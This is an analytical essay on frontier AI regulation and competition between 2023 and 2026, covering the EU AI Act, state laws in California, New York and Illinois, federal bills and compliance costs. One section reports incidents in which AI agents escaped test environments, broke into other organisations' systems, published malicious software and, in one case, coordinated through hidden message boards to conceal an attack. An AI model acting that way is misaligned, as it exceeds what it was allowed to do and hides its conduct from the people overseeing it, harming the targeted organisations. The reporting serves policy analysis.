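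On 1 October Gebru explicitly accused the companies of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws" (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). Two days earlier, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies had signed voluntary safety standards (Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, 2026). This supported her argument, because nobody can be fined for breaking a voluntary standard. Amodei's proposals of 30 November fit her account less well, since they included compulsory risk assessments and audits.

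Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, asked in November whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that journalists had assumed that the people who make AI must know best. He thought the industry had cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand. Ball wrote that the real counter-argument was about framing, not probabilities. That is a reasonable criticism of journalists, but a government deciding what to do still needs some idea of the probability.

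### Whether the dangers were still speculative

Critics in 2023 often called extreme risks speculative or imaginary. Supporters of the frontier agenda could then offer little more than forecasts, laboratory tests and analogies, but in 2026 they could point to actual incidents.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and then hacked Hugging Face. According to Futrelle, independent investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and attempts to cover it up, using secret message boards they had set up.

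Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model got into a live database and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. A third scanned about 9,000 targets.

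Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth case, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards, which is normal in such tests. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate.

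The configuration mistake supports Gebru's view that people should look first at the builders, but it does not explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain that case.

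In December, the institute published stronger evidence of what models can do. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test had no active defenders, the safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows that the models can carry out a difficult attack, but not that they would choose to or that they would succeed against an active security team.

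These events showed that an AI system could enter other people's computers without permission, and that a developer could fail to notice for months. To cause extinction, a system would also have to resist attempts to shut it down, keep going for much longer, and obtain some means of killing on an enormous scale. None of the incidents involved such a means. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thought it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is an expert's impression of how many of the ingredients were present, not an estimate that a takeover had a 50 per cent chance of happening. Hubinger's 10 per cent is also a personal estimate, and the incidents can't confirm it.

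The incidents were also present harms in the ordinary sense. The organisations that Claude and OpenAI's agents broke into had a complaint against an identifiable company, whether or not they believed AI could cause extinction.

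## What became law between 2023 and 2026

As of December 2026, no American or EU law required a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a frontier model. The companies whose models broke into other organisations' computers that year had not needed a licence to build those models. Legislators instead required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in Illinois from 2028, hire an auditor.

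### Biden's order and the EU's AI Act

Executive Order 14110 came first, in October 2023. A president cannot pass a statute alone, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. He used it to require reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

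The EU's AI Act has lasted longer than Biden's order and gives officials more power. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, although open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. At the prices Anderljung and colleagues assumed in 2023, a training run of that size would have cost about $10 million, so the law can cover companies that Biden's order would not have.

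A developer whose model is above the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to warrant these duties, and the Commission can extend them to a smaller model that it considers just as capable. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to comply.

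Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No American statute gives officials a comparable power over frontier models. But companies don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and a recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded. The AI Act does require checks before sale for high-risk uses such as hiring software, but the EU has postponed those rules, which are separate from the ones for models.

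### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the most ambitious American bill of the period. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan, annual outside audits and the ability to shut down every copy under their control. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

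This ban was stricter than a reporting duty, but it was not a licensing requirement, because the developer would have judged the risk itself. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that misjudged it. The maximum penalty would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in dangerous settings, and that a small specialised model might be just as harmful. Montgomery had made a similar argument to the Senate the year before. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the controversy helped move later state bills from liability towards transparency.

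Newsom also asked a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Anderljung and Brundage, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, were among the reviewers of the report's draft, so they had at least a small part in what followed. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener then rewrote another bill, SB 53, to include the group's findings, which strongly emphasised transparency and reporting.

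Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, who must publish a report on each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases, and may not silence employees who have reasonable cause to think the company is endangering the public. A large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation.

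Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model trained with $100 million of computing could have brought a $10 million penalty, ten times the maximum under SB 53. SB 53 also has no general ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. A company could still break the law by releasing a model that its own framework rules out, so its published promises have some legal force. But the company writes the framework and can revise an inconvenient promise as long as it publishes its reasons.

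### New York and Illinois

New York's law changed in a similar way within a few months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* explains that this version applied to developers who had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing. Like SB 1047, it barred them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A first violation of its main duties carried a fine of up to $10 million.

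That version never took effect. On 27 March 2026 Hochul signed an amendment that replaced it with a text much closer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment removed the ban on deployment. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1427* (2026), the maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company with little revenue will avoid them however much it spends on computing.

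New York's law has no whistleblower protections of its own, but it is stricter than California's in some other respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* also requires large developers to send that office regular summaries, normally quarterly, of their assessments of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Anderljung and colleagues had raised concerns about such use in 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them are exempt.

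The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* resembles a licensing requirement. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if important details change. The Paypers, a financial news site, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration.

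But the statement contains only the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe, and Section 1428 doesn't let the office reject a model as too dangerous. This makes the filing a registration requirement, which would keep out only a company unwilling to identify its owners. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. Over a year, the daily penalty comes to $365,000, or less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company in this tier.

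Illinois passed the third state law, SB 315, in 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the law closely tracks the other two but is the first state AI law to require independent auditors to assess developers' compliance. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later.

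An audit differs from a licence in when it happens and what it checks. An auditor in 2028 may find that a company ignored its own framework when it released a model the previous spring. The company could face a penalty, but the model would already have been on sale for months. An auditor who checks compliance also does not necessarily assess whether the framework was any good.

| Measure | Models and developers covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
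|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for mainly biological data) | Report training, security and test results to the government | None of its own | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All such models, with heavier duties presumed above 10²⁵ | Documentation; above the threshold, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
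| California SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶, with heavier duties for developers with revenue over $500 million | Published framework and model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
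| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Published framework and model reports, faster incident reports, registration | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus annual independent audits | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeats | Takes effect January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

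These laws matter outside the three states because a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for a single state. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and mentions similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

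### How much of the 2023 plan arrived

Governments have adopted most of the ideas in *Frontier AI Regulation* about getting information from companies. All three state laws require incident reports and publication, California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers, and Illinois requires audits.

Standards took a weaker form than in the 2023 proposal, under which a range of experts and consumer representatives would have helped write them. The American states instead let each large developer write its own framework, provided it covers certain subjects and takes account of national and international standards. A company that promises little may therefore find it easier to comply than one that promises a lot. The EU's code of practice is closer to a common standard, since independent experts drafted it with advice from hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups, but signing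 is voluntary.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a reasonable case for starting with compulsory transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Schuett and colleagues had recommended starting with broad principles for similar reasons. The institute is a free-market think tank, and such groups were among the strongest critics of licensing in 2023, so its approval suggests that publication duties avoid much of what they disliked.

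No form of licensing became law. The agency Altman proposed does not exist, and the framework Blumenthal and Hawley announced in September 2023 was not enacted. A U.S. Senate bill to create an AI Safety Review Office, which would have overseen frontier models, lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. Anderljung and colleagues had treated licences as a last resort, so the laws that passed are much closer to the early stages of their plan than to Altman's testimony.

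The accusation of classical capture fails the test that Wei and colleagues use, because capture requires a policy outcome and no licence was introduced. The leading companies therefore did not use one to shut out their rivals, though a critic could fairly answer that the warnings helped to prevent it. The absence of a licence also doesn't show what one would have done to small companies, so the arguments about cost and delay are as strong or weak as they were in 2023.

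The opposite suspicion, corrosive capture, has gained some support. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and neither ban is in force. New York also cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90% before the law took effect. These changes may have been sensible, since "unreasonable risk" is hard to define for a model whose abilities nobody fully understands. To call them capture, a critic would have to show that companies caused them and that they harmed the public.

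### Federal bills and state laws

Congress spent much of this period debating whether to let states regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. If the moratorium had survived, California probably could not have enforced SB 53, and no federal rules would have replaced that law. Supporters tried again later that year and failed. In December, Trump issued an executive order promising a federal standard, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for one (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus*, 2026).

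The first detailed bipartisan attempt was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with liability of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft also required an independent assessment, whereas an order Trump had signed a few days earlier created only voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

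In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill divides developers above 10²⁶ operations into tiers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). All would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework and pay for an annual audit. "Very large" ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need an outside body to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

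The spending test would close the gap in the state laws, because a company that had raised billions and sold little could still count as large. The compute threshold is less flexible. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let officials raise it but not lower it. That would protect small developers from a gradual expansion of the rules. But if better methods made models trained with less compute dangerous, a possibility the Carnegie Endowment had raised, officials would need a new law from Congress to cover them.

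The bill would license the outside bodies that examine very large developers, but not the models themselves. An applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and explain its methods. A licensed body would then judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a comparison close to the one Marcus recommended to the Senate in 2023.

Gomez's warning about credit ratings applies here, since each developer would choose and pay its own assessor, possibly from a small number. The bill offers some protection. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Congress's auditors would also report every year on the market for assessors and on their independence.

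The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets and, unlike the June draft, gives no expiry date for the limit on states. In November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a plan for the SAFE AI Act, which would instead make federal safety rules a minimum and let states go further.

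None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, and the SAFE AI Act was still an outline. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The power to block a model

The 2026 proposals nevertheless revived the idea, left out of the 2025 laws, of letting American officials stop a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The SAFE AI outline includes emergency authority too. California state recommendations published on 18 November also raised the possibility of emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau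 of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed version. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. A final order would require a written finding, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new one. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's ordinary maximum.

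A slow agency keeps a model off the market if the company needs a licence, but the company can release the model if the agency needs an order of this kind to block it. Officials therefore could not block a model through the kind of delay that Carpenter and Ezell described. Under the FRONTIER Act, they would have to make a case in writing and defend it, which should protect newcomers better than a licence would.

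It would not protect them completely. The emergency power covers every developer above the compute threshold, not just the largest. A 90-day suspension could ruin a startup that has spent its money on one model, even if the startup eventually wins in court. The bill also defines the trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, as a "present or impending" one, which leaves much to the secretary's judgement. Companies with regular access to the Commerce Department would have more opportunity to influence that judgement.

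Open-weight developers have a further reason to worry, because an order can't recall downloaded weights. An official who thought an open model might be dangerous would have to act before its release, based on forecasts and test results. The bill lists the release of weights among the changes that may require a new risk assessment. This is sensible if the danger is real, but it would give officials a reason to examine open models earlier than closed ones, much as Howard feared in 2023.

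In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to a September Reuters report, summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and override state laws. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Cruz was negotiating this bill even though he had once warned that Biden's order, which couldn't block anything, would protect established AI companies.

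The senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts on testing. This would amount to licensing if companies had to wait for the experts' verdict before releasing a model. If they could release it during testing, the government would instead have an emergency power to stop it. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, an August paper from a centrist think tank, favours compulsory vetting to determine whether a frontier model is safe to release.

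The same paper points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, is short of staff and money. With few examiners, compulsory vetting could produce the queue that critics of licensing predicted, and a large company could withstand the delay longer than a small one. Third Way wants the system to be "pro-competitive" and the centre to be properly funded, but Congress could easily require vetting without providing the money for it.

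Anderljung and colleagues had set two conditions for licensing: evidence that large-scale harm was possible and signs that other approaches were inadequate. The break-ins of 2026 make it easier to argue that the first condition has been met. The second is harder to judge because California's law is less than a year old and Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. Supporters of vetting can reply that waiting two years for the auditors' reports is risky when companies release new models every few weeks.

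## Whether frontier rules keep new companies out

Writing a safety framework, reporting incidents and hiring an auditor all cost money, even where companies don't need permission to release a model. Much of that cost is fixed, so the burden should be greatest for small companies. In 2023 critics could only guess at the amounts. Since then legislators have passed laws, analysts have estimated what some of the duties cost, and new companies have tried to catch up with the leading ones.

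### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier law costs each developer $5 million a year. That would be all of the revenue of a company that brings in $5 million a year, and 1 per cent of the revenue of one that brings in $500 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. At that rate its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the law would cost it about 0.007 per cent of that.

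California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. The last column shows the results if companies below that threshold pay nothing.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 100% | 0 |
| $100 million | 5% | 0 |
| $499 million | 1% | 0 |
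| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $68 billion | 0.007% | 0.007% |

The exemption fully protects startups, but a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold now has the heaviest burden as a share of revenue, about 136 times Anthropic's. Growing from $499 million to $501 million would add $2 million in revenue and $5 million in compliance costs. That is unlikely to stop a fast-growing company. Still, a company of that size is a more serious rival to Anthropic than a startup is, and the exemption doesn't cover it.

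According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators raised California's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. In the example, that change cuts the highest burden from 5 per cent of revenue to 1 per cent. The threshold applies to the previous year's revenue, which gives a growing company some warning. It also includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a large corporation does not count as small.

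New York defined large developers by their computing before it adopted the same revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Under the earlier definition, a startup that had raised enough money for a huge training run but had not yet sold anything would have had all the duties of a large developer.

Companies below the line still have some duties if they train a model above the compute threshold. In California they must report critical incidents and publish a short report on each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. If a developer already publishes a model card, it can include these details there, so the report should not cost much.

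### What compliance is likely to cost

The official estimates for SB 53 cover the government's costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) put the state Justice Department's costs at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly for eight staff, but gave no figure for developers. In New York, large developers will also share the regulator's costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). If those costs were also $2 million and ten companies split them equally, each would pay $200,000. Illinois also requires disclosure statements and fees, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

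Rinehart (2025) opposes New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. To gauge the burden on developers, Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the bill as it stood that June and estimate the hours of work it would require. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. Even the higher figure is less than 0.6 per cent of a $100 million training run.

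Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the law's costs were unpredictable, but it may only show that chatbots are bad at this kind of estimate. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, which tried the same method on other rules, called compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". New York's final law also lacks the June 2025 bill's outside audits and its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

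The most detailed estimate of compliance costs comes from The Future Society, a group that wanted stricter rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a demanding draft from the European Parliament, not the law that the EU eventually adopted. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system, and added up the costs.

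| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The largest model takes about 33 times the investment of the smallest, but its compliance cost is only about 70 per cent higher. Critics of licensing described this advantage of size, although the compliance costs are small for anyone who can afford to train such models.

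The percentages look low partly because The Future Society counted the full price of buying the chips, which a company can use again for its next model. The research group Epoch AI cites Anthropic as saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably took more computing than GPT-4, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $30 million, a compliance bill of about $1 million would be more than 3 per cent of the training cost, not 0.22 per cent. The Future Society also assumed that every company already had a team trying to make its models misbehave, but a newcomer might have to hire one.

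Illinois's annual audit could cost more than the paperwork. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it among the law's most burdensome requirements and suggests that developers consider a trial audit first, so a cautious company might pay for two. The Future Society expected an outside evaluation to cost about €100,000 to €410,000, but auditing a whole company's compliance will probably cost more than testing one model. Even so, the $5 million in the worked example looks high. If the audit cost $500,000, a company just above the revenue threshold would pay 0.1 per cent of its revenue.

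### How many developers the thresholds cover

The Commerce Department expected the regular reporting it proposed under President Biden's executive order to cover no more than 15 companies, all of them well resourced, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. That number included owners of large computing clusters as well as developers. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company that no longer met the criteria for reporting would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports saying that nothing had changed.

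The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers more developers. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least that much computing to train, and another 22 that might have. Twelve developers made the 33 models, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic making 19 of them. Only Grok-3 and perhaps Claude Opus 4 were estimated to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. Many of these estimates are rough because companies often don't disclose how much computing they used, so Epoch AI has to infer it from test scores.

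Being above a threshold does not always mean that a law applies. Some of the 12 developers are Chinese, and American and European rules do not cover a model offered only in China.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence from comparable regulation concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that regulators began enforcing on 25 May 2018. Websites use outside vendors to show ads, host videos and count visitors, and these vendors often handle personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites throughout 2018, connecting as if from France so that the sites would treat them as EU residents.

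One week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors and were more likely to keep large ones. An index of market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained market share. The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports the same two figures.

The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year. Advertising, which regulators watched most closely, became 25 per cent more concentrated at first and was still about 6 per cent more concentrated than before the law at the end of the year. But the rebound is hard to interpret, because websites had been adding vendors for years and Johnson and colleagues had no good control group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also imposed no fines in this market until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying. A strictly enforced law might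 have had a more lasting effect.

Johnson and colleagues cite other studies with similar findings. One, using data collected from the United States, also found increased concentration among these vendors. Another linked the GDPR to lower venture capital investment in European technology firms. The drop in investment may be more relevant to AI, since a new developer needs a lot of money before it has any customers.

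The GDPR study supports the idea that regulation can favour large companies, but there are good reasons not to apply its 17 per cent figure to AI. The GDPR covered small companies too, whereas the state AI laws exempt small developers from their heaviest duties. Part of the GDPR's effect also came from customers' choices. A website could get into trouble for sharing data with a careless vendor, so a well-known vendor seemed safer. The state AI laws put no similar duty on a bank that buys access to a model, although the bank might still prefer a supplier with a clean audit.

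AI could also be more vulnerable than web technology because it may have fewer competitors. If a dozen companies can build a frontier model, losing one matters more than losing one of hundreds of advertising vendors.

The size of the fines may also keep companies out. Under the GDPR, websites with few EU visitors dropped more vendors than websites with many. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because the law bases its maximum fine on worldwide revenue, so a site risked a large penalty for a small part of its business. The EU's AI Act also bases fines on worldwide revenue. A new American developer with few European customers might therefore decide not to sell in the EU, leaving European buyers with less choice.

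### Scale and the companies that entered anyway

The market for frontier models might be concentrated even without regulation. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several can. Training is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so the company with the most customers can spread its training costs most widely. They expected strong competition among models behind the frontier.

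The worked example supports Korinek and Vipra's emphasis on scale. A company with $500 million in revenue that pays for a $100 million training run spends 20 per cent of its revenue on that run and 1 per cent on compliance. Abolishing the law would barely change its position against Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra thought natural monopoly made quality and safety standards more necessary, since a monopolist's customers can't easily go elsewhere. A critic of licensing could reply, also reasonably, that regulators should be especially reluctant to add a barrier to a market that already has such high ones.

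In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) attribute 90 per cent of the training compute they counted for 2023 to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The single largest model used 46 per cent of the year's total in 2020, 15 per cent in 2022 and about 37 per cent in 2023. These figures do not show a steady movement towards monopoly, and Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train models at the largest scale.

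New companies did enter frontier AI development. In December 2023 The Future Society could name only two private developers with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, OpenAI and, subject to confirmation, Inflection. Epoch AI counted 12 in mid-2025, including xAI and Mistral, both founded in 2023, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. But about half of the 12 were large companies with another business, such as Nvidia, Huawei and the oil company Aramco, which could easily have paid for compliance. Entry also did not guarantee survival, as Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in 2024.

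Chinese developers of open-weight models have been the most surprising competitors. The California privacy committee named DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. R1 is not on Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so it was probably well below California's threshold. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the leading open-weight model. A company can therefore get fairly close to the frontier without matching the leaders' spending.

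This is good evidence that the cost of computing had not closed the market, but it can't show what licensing would have done, because no American or British developer needed a licence. Some of the companies that entered might have been discouraged by one. The compliance estimates don't settle the question either, since they leave out the delay that critics of licensing feared. If a startup spends $20 million a month and has to wait three months for a decision, the wait costs it $60 million, 12 times the annual compliance bill in the worked example.

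China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required security assessments and official filings for many services offered to the public since August 2023. Chinese companies kept entering the market, so some government review before release is compatible with competition. However, the Chinese review is largely concerned with political content, and a government that wants national champions has a reason not to delay them. China's experience is therefore weak evidence of how an American safety agency would have treated a startup.

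A licence that covered only developers in the United States could have protected OpenAI from American startups but not from Z.ai, whose weights Americans could still have downloaded. To keep out that competition, the government would have had to restrict the use of foreign models too.

### Fine-tuners, open models and rising compute

Most businesses adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California and New York count the computing used for fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular purpose, as well as for the original training. Even so, fine-tuning a very large open model should not make a small company a frontier developer under California's definition, which covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations.

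Sacks's complaint about the burden on small custom models therefore doesn't apply to the California law. It would have applied better to New York's June 2025 bill, which Rinehart reported extended to models built on top of the covered ones. The exemption in New York's final law removes that problem, and accredited universities are also exempt when they do academic research. The position in the EU was less clear, but Epoch AI understood in mid-2025 that a fine-tuned version would count as a separate model only if it significantly changed the original model's risk.

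For open-weight developers, the type of duty a law imposes matters more than the cost of complying. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects and still miss high-performing models. R1 supports the second concern. Whether the rules burden open-source projects depends on what the law requires. SB 53 lets developers explain whether and how they reduce catastrophic risks, without prescribing a standard. The developer of an open model can therefore comply by describing its safeguards honestly, without monitoring its users.

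Fixed thresholds will cover more models as companies use more computing power. Kumar and Manning projected the growth of AI computing and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. They estimated that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 per cent range 103 to 306), and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶ (45 to 148). The figures are for models rather than companies, and they include some models that the laws would not cover. The forecast may be too low, because the database they used leaves out many less prominent models.

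The revenue thresholds in the American state laws would protect most small developers from this growth. The EU's rules have only a compute threshold, so a small company that trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 could have the same duties as Google, unless the European Commission exempts its model or raises the threshold first. California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

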